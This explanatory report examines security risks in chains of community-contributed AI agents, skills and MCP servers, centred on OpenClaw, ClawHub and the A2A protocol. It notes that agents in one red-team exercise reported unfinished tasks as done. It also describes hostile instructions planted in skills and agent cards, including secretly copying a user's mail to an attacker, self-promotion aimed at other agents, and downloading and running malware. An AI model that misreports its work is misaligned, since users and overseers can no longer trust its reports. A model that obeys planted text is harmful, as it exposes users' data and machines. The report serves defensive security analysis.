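# Security risks of chaining community-contributed AI agents that act on the web

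## What open agent platforms do and what they are built from

An open agent platform is software that lets a language model carry out tasks for a person and lets anyone publish parts for it to use. The user asks for a web search, a tidier mailbox or a spreadsheet analysis, and an agent picks from tens of thousands of contributed parts to do the job, often without asking the user anything further. Most of those parts come from people the user has never met. A task that uses four of them depends on the people who wrote them, on every web page the parts read, and on what the parts pass to one another. A chain is a set of parts in which the output of one feeds or steers another. Chains have security problems that a single program from one vendor does not, and most of these problems come from how the parts work, where they run and whose permissions they use.

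### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out through a tool, and the program returns the result to the model as text before the model chooses again. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a web search, a mailbox or a code runner. To find the price of a bicycle pump for a user, for example, the model writes a search request, reads the results, requests one of the pages, reads it and writes an answer.

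*OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop for one of the early open platforms. The platform prompts the model to write in a format that a parser can read, and the parser turns the text into program code or a call to an outside service. In the paper's notation, the agent has a history *h* of the conversation so far and picks an action *aₜ* from the set available to it. The action moves the world from state *sₜ* to *sₜ₊₁* and returns an observation *oₜ₊₁*, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a stop signal. The agent sees only the observations, not the state. For example, it sees a competitor's website only as the text a tool returned, and if that text is wrong, the agent has no other view of the site to compare it with.

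The model also receives long standing instructions before the user's first message. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on Apple desktop computers, includes a capture of these instructions from OpenClaw, the open-source agent that became the most talked-about of these platforms in 2026. The instructions were more than 33,000 characters long, listed 53 skills, and covered tools for scheduling jobs and managing sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent can start. Seven files from the user's workspace supplied about 414 of the 675 lines.

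### Skills, MCP servers and where they run

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as usually being a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, that holds a name, a short description and a procedure in ordinary language. The folder also holds any scripts and reference documents the procedure needs. The agent loads the skill when a request seems to fit the description. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for PDF files. The skill's description covers any request that mentions PDFs, and its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script that extracts the text.

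A skill runs with the permissions of the agent that loads it. That agent usually runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so a script in a skill can typically open any file the user can. A skill's access also depends on the host program. As Li and colleagues point out, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with full local permissions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. Someone reading only the file cannot tell which of these environments a given user has.

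Skill authors rarely declare what their skills need. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran a pattern-matching program over 64,324 skills. They found text that pointed to shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer directly, in 58% of the skills, and text that pointed to network access in 57%. These text matches don't show whether an agent would execute anything. Only 450 of the roughly 154,000 matches across all kinds of privilege came from a field in which the author had declared the capability, and the rest came from the body of the skill. A user who wants to know which capabilities a skill will use therefore has to read it. Even a declaration would not bind the skill, because the Agent Skills standard does not provide for enforcing it.

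An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in November 2024. Developers previously needed up to M × N separate connectors to link M applications to N tools. With a common protocol, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N. The server lists its tools and the parameters each one accepts, a more structured format than the free prose of a skill. The agent then fills in the parameters and makes the call.

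Some MCP servers run on the user's machine with the user's rights. Others run on someone else's machine. These cannot open the user's files on their own, but they receive whatever the agent sends them and hold any account key the user has given them. One package can combine both arrangements. For example, the social media plugin *RADAAR*, listed on ClawHub, has a one-line installation on the user's side, but all 94 of its tools forward their work to the vendor's MCP server.

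A contributed part can also be a whole agent with its own model and tools. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, other agents find it through a machine-readable "agent card". Agents, tools, skills and MCP servers are all components, and the person or group that contributes a component is its publisher.

### Publishers and registries

Most publishers list only a few skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 6,309 skill listings by 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces. The median publisher had one listing, 19 publishers had more than 20, and the largest had 266. The sample favours skills of middling popularity, so the pattern may differ among the most popular ones. Large companies also publish skills. *@skills* (2026) counts 138 official skills from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google, among others.

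Users find and install components through a registry, which is a public catalogue. With Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, a single command adds a skill to any of many agent products. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, shows each skill's version history, download count, stars and security scan results. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files and, according to Yang and colleagues, runs no scanner. The file count is a poor measure of how many different skills exist, because some repositories re-host large collections of other people's work.

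### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Early open agents came with a fixed set of tools. AutoGPT, a command-line program released in 2023, could browse the web and had 15 tools when Xie and colleagues compared agent platforms that September. Their own platform, OpenAgents, was designed for people who do not program and split the work among three agents. The Data Agent wrote and ran Python and database queries, searched for public datasets and drew charts. The Plugins Agent could call more than 200 outside services, such as shopping, news and weather, and chose among them itself if the user did not. The Web Agent controlled the user's browser through an extension, while a chat agent broke the request into smaller tasks and passed them on. The OpenAgents team assembled the tools itself from existing catalogues.

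AI companies opened that kit to outside contributors in steps, and Li and colleagues argue that each step traded constraint for expressiveness. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, which ran from 2023 to April 2024, kept a contributor's code on the contributor's own server and limited it to a declared list of operations. OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. Few developers adopted them. MCP removed the central review and allowed servers to run on the user's machine. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which anyone who can write instructions can author, and that December it released the format as an open standard. Several dozen agent products now support it.

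The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. The project was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. According to *Agents Unleashed*, a post on a technology news site made it famous in late January 2026. It drew two million visitors within days. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used OpenClaw, describes it as an agent that runs on the user's machine, executes shell commands, browses the web, reads and writes files, and sends messages by email, WhatsApp and Telegram.

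Everyday uses of these agents are modest. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, describes an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and forwards the important ones to Telegram. In another example, the user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt and sends the answer. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes more ambitious agents that compare products, group them by use and prepare purchasing plans for several sites.

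In February 2026 Steinberger, who blogs as steipete, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open. The nonprofit foundation launched that summer with a full-time staff, and its launch announcement on the OpenClaw blog lists NVIDIA and Microsoft products that build on the code. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, found that public interest had cooled substantially from a peak in March. The version he covered, from the end of August, had 933 contributors and was aimed more at teams and companies, with shared sessions, finer permissions and stronger sandboxing. Franzen judged that OpenClaw could by then provide the isolation its critics had asked for, though not necessarily by default. That autumn, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added a way to discover installed skills.

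ClawHub kept growing after the trend had passed. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, a net gain of about 350 a day in the spring and 130 a day in early summer. Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 skills for their November paper, though the two teams may have counted differently.

Use is harder to measure than size. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) records that the core code had 337,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub by 26 March. ClawHub's listings had 62 million downloads in total in June. The median listing had 515, and the top tenth accounted for 47% of the total. The foundation's headline figure is 4.5 million "new claws" a week. The foundation did not define the term, and one person can presumably start several, so the figure is not a count of users.

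### A weekly price report

An invented but ordinary task shows how such parts fit together. The owner of a small bicycle parts shop wants a report emailed to three colleagues every Monday morning, comparing the shop's prices with those of five competitors. The owner's agent acts as the orchestrator, splitting up the task and deciding which part acts next. It uses four components from four different publishers: a search agent that finds the current product pages, a skill for extracting prices from web pages, an analysis agent that writes and runs code, and a mail tool.

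| Part | Where it runs | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (the owner's agent) | The owner's computer | The request, and what every other part returns | Start the other parts, run commands, read and write the owner's files |
| Search agent | Its publisher's server | The names of competitors and products; search results | Send queries and return page addresses with summaries |
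| Page-reading skill | The owner's computer, inside the owner's agent | The competitors' web pages | Anything the owner's agent can do |
| Analysis agent | The owner's computer | The extracted prices, the shop's price list with its purchase costs, earlier reports | Write and run code, and reach any file or network address open to the owner unless a sandbox prevents it |
| Mail tool | Its publisher's MCP server | The report and the addresses; also the mailbox, because the owner granted access to it | Send a message to anyone in the owner's name |

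The page-reading skill and the mail tool have more access than their jobs require. The skill has to turn a web page into a list of prices, but it has full access to the owner's computer. The mail tool needs to send one message a week to three people, but it can send mail to anyone. Some of the other parts look harmless on their own, such as the search agent, which handles text from strangers but can't access the shop's files. Together, though, the parts form a chain that reads strangers' pages, holds the shop's purchase costs and can send mail to any address.

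With a single trusted user, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The project's maintainers describe this in the OpenClaw security documentation as a deliberate choice and "not a vulnerability by itself". Otherwise, the owner would probably have to be at the keyboard to approve commands for a report scheduled for Monday morning.

### Who might interfere

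Each publisher controls a component's text and code, both when the owner installs it and in every later version. As the table implies, a hostile publisher could use the page-reading skill to get into the owner's computer, or use the search agent to see queries and shape the answers. Hundreds of malicious skills have already turned up on ClawHub.

Someone who writes a web page can supply text to an agent without being part of the chain or having an account on any registry. The model receives that text in the same stream as everything else it is given about the task. One of the five competitors could write such text, and so could a customer who leaves a review on a product page. People who can message an agent are in much the same position. The OpenClaw maintainers write that most failures are not exotic exploits but cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

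Another agent in the chain can also be an adversary. The analysis agent cannot see how the search agent chose its pages, and the A2A protocol allows this by design. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that A2A lets agents work together without exposing their plans, tools or prompts, which suits companies that want to cooperate while keeping their methods private but makes verification harder. An agent may pass on harmful material because its publisher built it to or because it has read a hostile page, and the receiving agent gets the same message either way. According to the OpenClaw documentation, an agent outside a sandbox can read and message the sessions of all other agents in the same installation unless the operator restricts this, because the design treats one installation as one zone of trust.

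### Attacks and honest mistakes

Much of what goes wrong in such a chain doesn't involve an attacker. The page-reading skill may take the crossed-out price for the current one. The analysis code may treat a missing price as zero, and the colleagues then read that a competitor's brake pads are free. Xie and colleagues ran into similar problems as soon as they released their agents to the public, when advertisements changed page layouts and CAPTCHAs appeared in the middle of tasks.

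Three years later the error rates remain high. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw completed 42% of a set of everyday errands, against 71% for Fo, an agent that ran with the study's own instructions. Some of OpenClaw's failures came from missing tools, such as a way to track an open task, so poor judgement does not explain the whole gap. The paper also cites an earlier exercise in which Shapira and colleagues played the attacker against OpenClaw agents and saw them report unfinished tasks as done. An agent could also falsely say it had sent Monday's report without an attacker being involved. One user in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) complained of waste, describing an agent that used 2.88 million tokens, the units of text by which many model providers charge, in half an hour of small jobs such as playing a song.

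Yang and colleagues sort skills by intent and harm to separate attacks from accidents. A skill is malicious if its author designed it to compromise the user, whether or not it succeeds. It is risky if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour can do damage, and benign if its purpose is legitimate and it shows no harmful behaviour. It is suspicious if nobody can establish the intent, as with unexplained hidden instructions. The same criteria can be applied to a web page or an agent's message.

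The distinction between accidental errors and deliberate manipulation matters for testing. If the shop owner checks a hundred old reports by hand and finds two wrong prices, that is a fair estimate of how often the chain makes mistakes, as long as the competitors' pages stay much the same. It doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker can choose the week and the product, and can try again after a failure. Intent is also the hardest thing to infer from the result, because a competitor's wrong price produces the same row in Monday's table whether it was listed by accident or to mislead the shop.

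## How contributed agents and tools are joined into a chain

The weekly price report is easiest to examine as a graph, with a dot for each component and an arrow wherever the output of one component feeds another or decides what it does next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, use the same picture for any system of several agents:

MAS = (A, C), with A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} and C = {cᵢⱼ : 1 ≤ i, j ≤ n}

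A is the set of agents and C is the set of connections, with cᵢⱼ running from agent i to agent j. In this definition, a tool is part of the agent that calls it. For a chain of contributed components, it makes sense to give tools and skills their own nodes, since each may come from a different publisher.

Agents and tools in a chain pass along data, such as a list of prices, and what Triedman and colleagues call metadata, which includes status reports, error messages and progress notes. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent acts next, so it can try something else when a page fails to load. This also allows control-flow hijacking, an attack in which outside content changes the orchestrator's choice.

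The owner can use the graph to trace where a stranger's text might end up. In the price report, arrows lead from a competitor's web page through the page-reading skill into the owner's agent, and from there to the mail tool. The owner created that path by installing the four components together, and none of the four publishers designed it.

### Fixed orders, orchestrators and ledgers

In the simplest arrangement, the agents act in a fixed order. Every Monday the search agent would go first, then the page-reading skill, the analysis agent and the mail tool, so the owner knows the sequence before the run. But if a competitor redesigns its site and the extraction comes back empty, the mail tool sends the report anyway, unless someone wrote a check for that case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes frameworks that allow such checks by representing agent steps as nodes of a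 graph and putting conditions on the edges. It notes that explicit states are easier to test than a loop whose logic is implicit.

A central orchestrator is more flexible. At each step, it chooses among all the other agents based on what the last one returned. The same request can therefore take different routes on different runs. Testing covers only the routes taken during the test, which may not include the one the chain takes after an unusual error message.

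In *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a system built at Microsoft, the orchestrator works from two written ledgers. It first fills a "task ledger" with known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then reads a description of each agent on the team and writes a plan in ordinary language. Before each step, it fills in a "progress ledger" by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether the team is making progress, which agent should act next, and what to ask of that agent. When the count of stalled steps passes a limit, which was two in the experiments, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then restart with cleared contexts.

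The ledger helps the team recover from mistakes, but it can also preserve them. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in such systems, models the ledger as a shared memory that every agent can reach. A wrong entry can therefore affect agents with no direct connection to the one that supplied it. The entry can also persist after a new plan is made, because the agents' memory of earlier work is cleared but the ledger is kept. The orchestrator may still correct the entry when it revises the facts.

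How well an orchestrator chooses agents depends on the information it has about them. In the version of Magentic-One that *AgentX* (2025) tested, each MCP server was assigned to one agent, and the orchestrator's only information about the agents was their descriptions. Relying on descriptions is reasonable when the system's developer writes them, but on an open platform the publisher of each component writes its description.

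### Choosing skills and tools by their descriptions

Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* describes the standard three-stage procedure for loading a skill. When a session starts, the host program scans certain folders for skills and gives the model only each skill's name and description, which take about 50 to 100 tokens per skill. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, it loads the full instructions. It opens the skill's scripts and reference documents only when the instructions require them.

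Most host programs leave the second stage to the model's judgement instead of matching keywords. The page-reading skill is used for Monday's report because its description resembles the owner's request. The model might never load a better skill if its description is vague, and might load a poor one all the time because its description is broad.

The guide also recommends that the host program keep a skill's instructions intact when it shortens a long conversation, since the agent would otherwise get worse at the task without any visible error. It also recommends letting the agent read files in the skill's folder without asking the user each time. Both recommendations are sensible for a legitimate skill, but they also keep a malicious skill's instructions in force for the whole session and reduce the number of prompts the user sees.

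When two skills have the same name, the one in the current project folder by convention overrides the one the user installed for general use. Someone who downloads a project from the internet could therefore replace a familiar skill without noticing. The guide suggests logging a warning, and loading project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

Under the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host program puts the name and description of every tool a server lists into the model's context, so a tool's description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. A server can also attach annotations, which are hints about how a tool behaves. The protocol's draft specification requires host programs to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That is a good rule, but the model still has to read the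 descriptions to choose a tool.

### Skills that depend on other skills

A skill's instructions can direct the agent to use another skill, which may rely on a third. The user chose only the first, called the root skill. Anything that the root skill's dependencies bring in is a transitive dependency.

For *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1.43 million of the 1.64 million skills that SkillsMP listed on 6 June 2026 and wrote a program to recover each skill's dependencies from its metadata, prose and scripts. About 37% of the skills depended on something: 9% on another skill, 15% on a software package and 22% on an outside service such as an MCP server, with some overlap. Only 1.4% had a metadata field for declaring dependencies. For the rest, any dependencies appear only in the instructions and scripts.

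A skill's name may not be enough to identify it. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills shared their name with another skill, and nearly all the shared names belonged to skills with different contents. Two computers told to use the same named skill for charts could therefore run different software. Only a fifth of the skills had a version number.

Skills also inherit software packages from the skills they reuse. npm and PyPI are the main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. Of all the npm dependencies Jia and colleagues counted across skills, 71.87% were inherited through another skill, as were 73.33% of the PyPI dependencies. For example, 1,495 skills named the npm package rimraf directly, and another 5,160 got it through skills they reused. In the most extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages,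 but its full dependency graph contained 1,754 packages. The median skill, by contrast, had only half as many transitive dependencies as direct ones.

Jia and colleagues wanted to see what a reviewer would miss. They searched for potentially dangerous skills, packages and services, then counted how many root skills could reach them and how many of those could do so only through a dependency.

| What the root skill can reach | Root skills | Only through a dependency | Share |
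|---|---|---|---|
| Skill publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 | 13.4% |
| Text pattern for running remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 | 63.8% |
| Text pattern for dangerous code | 3,342 | 2,621 | 78.4% |
| Text pattern for prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 | 64.6% |
| Text pattern for stealing credentials | 1,189 | 812 | 68.3% |
| Text pattern for persistence or backdoors | 454 | 273 | 60.1% |
| Text pattern for exposed secrets | 577 | 377 | 65.3% |
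| Publicly reported vulnerable or malicious MCP service | 29 | 27 | 93.1% |

For the six text patterns, 60–78% of the affected root skills looked clean to anyone who read only the root skill. These percentages cover only affected skills, and the largest group, 6,097, is less than half a percent of the collection. A pattern match is only a reason to look more closely, because many legitimate installers also download and run code. The row for skills already reported as malicious is better evidence of danger, and a root-level review would miss a much smaller share there.

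The program that drew these graphs found 98% of the dependencies in 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. When several skills shared a name, it had to guess which one the name referred to. An agent may never follow a dependency that exists in the text, so the graphs show only what a skill could bring in.

Some skills can't sensibly be reviewed one at a time because they refer to each other in a loop. A change to one skill in the loop can affect every skill that leads into it. Among root skills with dependencies, 30% had a loop somewhere in their dependency graph. One collection on the safekeeping of Bitcoin has 140 skills, all linked in such a loop.

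Jia and colleagues recommend that registries require a manifest, a file that lists a skill's dependencies by type, source and version. They also want package managers to add a command that checks the whole dependency graph for known vulnerabilities. These changes would save reviewers much of the work of tracing dependencies. However, skill developers would have to fill in the manifest honestly, and the command would miss vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet.

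### Delegating a task to another publisher's agent

Google released A2A, the protocol for handing work to other agents, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Its first stable version dates from March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August 2026 the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

Suppose the owner's agent has to find the competitors' product pages and has the address of a search agent. It fetches that agent's card, a file at a fixed location on the publisher's domain. The card contains a name, a description, the addresses at which the agent accepts work, the login methods and a list of "skills". These skills are short descriptions of what the agent offers, with tags and sample requests, and are unrelated to SKILL.md packages. The host program puts the text into the model's context, and the model decides whether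 the agent suits the job. If it does, the owner's agent sends a message, and the search agent opens a task with an identifier. The owner's agent can then check whether the task is working, waiting for input, completed or failed. It receives the result at the end but cannot see how the search agent got it.

The protocol checks some of the card's contents. For instance, an agent that does not advertise push notifications must return an error when a client asks for them. The protocol has no such check for the skills. Ghumare describes the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation", since their purpose is to win work from other agents.

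The protocol doesn't specify how the owner's agent gets the address. A company can run a registry where agents search for cards by skill, tag or provider, as the A2A Project suggests, but whoever runs the registry decides how cards get into it. Ghumare notes that there is no standard registry and no agreed meaning for the skills on a card, so either a language model has to judge which agent suits a task or the user has to draw up a list by hand. The list is safer, but it gives up much of the convenience of an open platform.

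### How many agent cards are misleading

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million registered domains on the public web for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. This count excludes agents inside company networks and probably misses many on subdomains. Still, most of the traffic between strangers' agents that A2A was designed for evidently didn't exist yet.

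Two reviewers independently read all 310 cards and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 of the 310 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. In the middle of ordinary marketing text, it included an instruction for other agents to recommend this one ahead of its rivals. The reviewers judged only the text, so a card they classed as benign may still belong to a dishonest agent.

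Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide the possible manipulations into three groups. Some use hidden instructions or inflated performance claims to influence which agent the orchestrator selects. Others misrepresent what the agent can do, for example by listing abilities that it lacks or that do not fit its stated purpose. The rest hide a manipulation from automated checks.

They also built a checker that verifies a card's format, applies fixed rules to its wording, and passes the text to a separate language model. This model has no tools or memory, so it can do little harm if the card misleads it. They tested nine models for this step on three sets of cards: the 310 real ones, 600 altered versions of 60 benign real cards, and 260 cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up. Four of the nine show the range of results.

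| Model | Made-up attacks caught | Altered real cards caught (false alarms) | Untrustworthy real cards caught (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 97.0% (1.7%) | 89.3% (5.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 88.0% (15.0%) | 100% (45.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8% | 68.8% (0.0%) | 82.1% (0.7%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 33.7% (5.0%) | 96.4% (14.9%) |

The scoring was stricter in the first two columns, where calling a malicious card merely suspicious counted as a miss. Results still varied widely between models given the same instructions and the same 260 made-up cards. The best model caught 92.3% and the worst 25.8%.

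False alarms matter as much as detections because most real cards are harmless. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious real cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Operators who relied on it would have to either reject many harmless agents or read the cards themselves, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

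The experiments tested whether a model could recognise a manipulated card. They did not test how often an orchestrator would have given the task to an agent with such a card, which would presumably vary between orchestrators. An attacker who had access to the checker and could revise a card until it passed would probably evade detection more often than the made-up attacks did.

### What a signature on a card proves

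A2A allows publishers to sign their cards. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature, and signs it with a private key. The owner's agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a word since the card was signed. Signing is optional, and a signature helps only if the client checks it. AG2, a framework for building agents, can check every card its client takes in, including those from a registry or a local cache.

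A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the card's exact text. If the owner knows whose key it is, the signature also shows who issued the card. This protects against a forger who copies a trusted agent's card and changes the address where work is sent.

Signing an agent's card doesn't protect against a publisher who lies. If the publisher claims 99% accuracy on the card and the agent achieves 40%, the signature is still valid. With a signed card, the shop owner could find out which company runs the search agent, but not whether one of the five competitors pays that company for a better position in the results. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key.

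### Why reviewing each component is not enough

Suppose that a registry reviewed every component carefully and all four in the price report passed. It is tempting to conclude that the chain is safe, but this does not follow:

1. A review covers a component's own text and code, with the inputs and permissions the reviewer had in mind.
2. In a chain, other components supply the inputs, and the reviewer usually doesn't know which ones.
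3. Some harms take two or more components, each of which behaves acceptably when judged alone.
4. Therefore every component can pass its review and the chain can still do harm.

Passing a set of checks does not prove that a chain is safe, but this does not imply that any particular chain is dangerous.

The second premise rests partly on the number of possible combinations. The 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues crawled form about 3.6 billion pairs, not counting larger groups, and no registry can test them all. A user who has installed ten skills has only 45 pairs to check, so checking combinations in the user's own software is more promising than checking them in the registry.

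Concrete cases support the third premise. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated with a calendar server, a tool for running code and a calendar entry written by the attacker. Both tools worked as intended. The project concludes that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

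In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment called Sequential Tool Attack Chains, in which sequences of individually harmless tools led to attack success rates above 90%. They also looked for risky combinations among the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. They labelled each skill by what its output might contain and what its input could trigger, then applied nine rules for matching the two. One rule pairs skills that return unchecked text from outside with skills that run their input as a command. They found 499 skills with at least one such risk and report that these form a single network with 75,373 connections. However, they count two skills as connected if they share a type of risk, whether or not one would ever pass anything to the other, so this figure doesn't measure the number of working attacks.

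If reviewers rejected the first premise and assumed the worst about every input, useful tools would fail review. A mail tool that sends any text to any address, for example, would fail because it could send the shop's purchase costs to a competitor.

Developers can restrict the interfaces between components, as engineers have long done to build safe systems from separately tested parts. Suppose component X can only produce outputs in a set G, and reviewers have shown that component Y is safe for every input in a set I. If G lies entirely within I, connecting X to Y cannot make Y unsafe. In the price report, a small program could sit between the page-reading skill and the analysis agent and let through only product codes from the shop's own list and prices between 1 and 5,000 euros, so a competitor couldn't hide an instruction in a price. Another program could limit the mail tool to the three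 colleagues' addresses.

For some chains, this reply answers the argument. It works best when the order is fixed, because the owner can then list every connection and restrict each one. When an orchestrator picks components as it runs, the owner would need to restrict every possible connection, including those to skills installed later.

Checking the form of information also works only when that form is narrow. Search results and customer reviews have to be free text to be useful, and a rule that requires "text" accepts any text. A program can at least check the parameters of MCP tools. Skills have no equivalent check, since their instructions go straight into the context of the agent that uses them. Information in a narrow form can also be false. If a competitor lists a brake pad at 3 euros when the real price is 30, the false price would still pass the check.

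Finally, the restricted interface has to be the only way for data to leave the component. The page-reading skill runs with all the owner's permissions, so its scripts could open the file of purchase costs and send it over the network without going through the program that checks the prices.

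## Malicious contributions and how common they are

Whether the page-reading skill in the price report misuses its access to the shop's files depends mostly on who wrote it. Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from well under 1% to nearly half, largely because the studies counted different things.

### Malicious, vulnerable or just powerful

Registries contain vulnerable components as well as malicious ones. A vulnerable component has an honest publisher but contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Many components are neither malicious nor vulnerable but need powerful access to do their job. A skill that trades shares, for example, needs access to the user's brokerage account.

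In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk compared all the skills on ClawHub with 76 that they had confirmed to be malicious. Skills with direct access to money made up 8.7% of ClawHub and 10% of the malicious group, so that kind of access barely helps to identify malicious skills. Deceptive instructions were a much stronger sign, appearing in 2.6% of ClawHub skills and 91% of the malicious group. Some of that difference arises because the team found the malicious skills by investigating those its own detectors had flagged.

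Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a skill that told agents to check its website every few hours and download any new instructions. The Snyk team points out that whoever controlled the website could have given new orders to the agents of 1.5 million users, although plenty of ordinary software updates itself the same way. A vulnerable skill can also harm its own publisher. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 12 working credentials in a collection of 238,180 skills, mostly keys to AI services that a stranger could have used at the owner's expense.

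### Scripts and prose

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called math-calculator that offered to do arithmetic. One of its scripts opened a connection to an attacker's computer, letting the attacker run commands on the user's machine. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports functionally identical code, differing only in the address, in a malicious Python package on PyPI.

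Another skill, for handling email, needed no script. Its instructions told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not to mention this to the user. A person would probably refuse, but the usual reader of a skill is an agent built to follow instructions.

According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, many of the malicious skills on ClawHub contained no malicious code. They contained instructions for the agent to download and run a file from somewhere else. Ordinary malware scanners compare files with samples of known malware, or run a program and watch what it does. Neither method detects an instruction written in English, which matches no known malware and does nothing when a scanner runs the skill's scripts. Legitimate skills include similar instructions, since much software needs other software to work. To tell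 them apart, a scanner has to check what the link leads to and whether the task calls for it. Google Cloud similarly notes that the instruction files coding agents read in a project can affect security without containing exploit code.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 flaws in the 157 malicious skills they confirmed. They found 84.2% of the flaws in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. An instruction file often contains commands for the agent to run, so not every flaw in SKILL.md is an attempt to persuade the agent. The most common flaw, with 159 cases, was a command to download and run outside code, and the researchers class about a third of all the flaws as attacks at the level of instructions. A scanner that skips SKILL.md will therefore miss most of the flaws, but one that searches it for dangerous commands can find many of them without interpreting the prose.

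### The ClawHub campaigns

By early February 2026, Koi Security had checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc.

According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the skills in this early wave were disguised as useful tools. Their instructions listed another program as a prerequisite, and agents that followed them downloaded and ran malware. On Macs this was often Atomic macOS Stealer, which collects passwords and other private data. A separate group of skills sent the private keys of users' cryptocurrency wallets to the attacker over Telegram.

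Other companies reported different figures. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills within a few days, and Guo and colleagues cite a count of 1,184 by the security company Antiy.

These figures do not show how many attackers there are. The Snyk team found that one party had generated more than 40 skills automatically. Of the 703 real-world malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected for MalSkillBench, 81% came from two accounts. One person with a script can add hundreds of malicious skills to a registry, and banning one account can quickly remove most of a registry's malicious skills.

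ClawHub responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reports that ClawHub uploads the complete skill so that an AI model can assess its behaviour, which goes further than matching known malware. ClawHub also added its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocks downloads of skills it has flagged as malicious. According to the security company Penligent, OpenClaw itself warned that a VirusTotal scan cannot catch every abuse written in ordinary language.

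Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two were disguised as assistants for traders and installed Mac malware in nearly the same way as the ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Another skill delivered Atomic macOS Stealer from the same server as the February campaign, which was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

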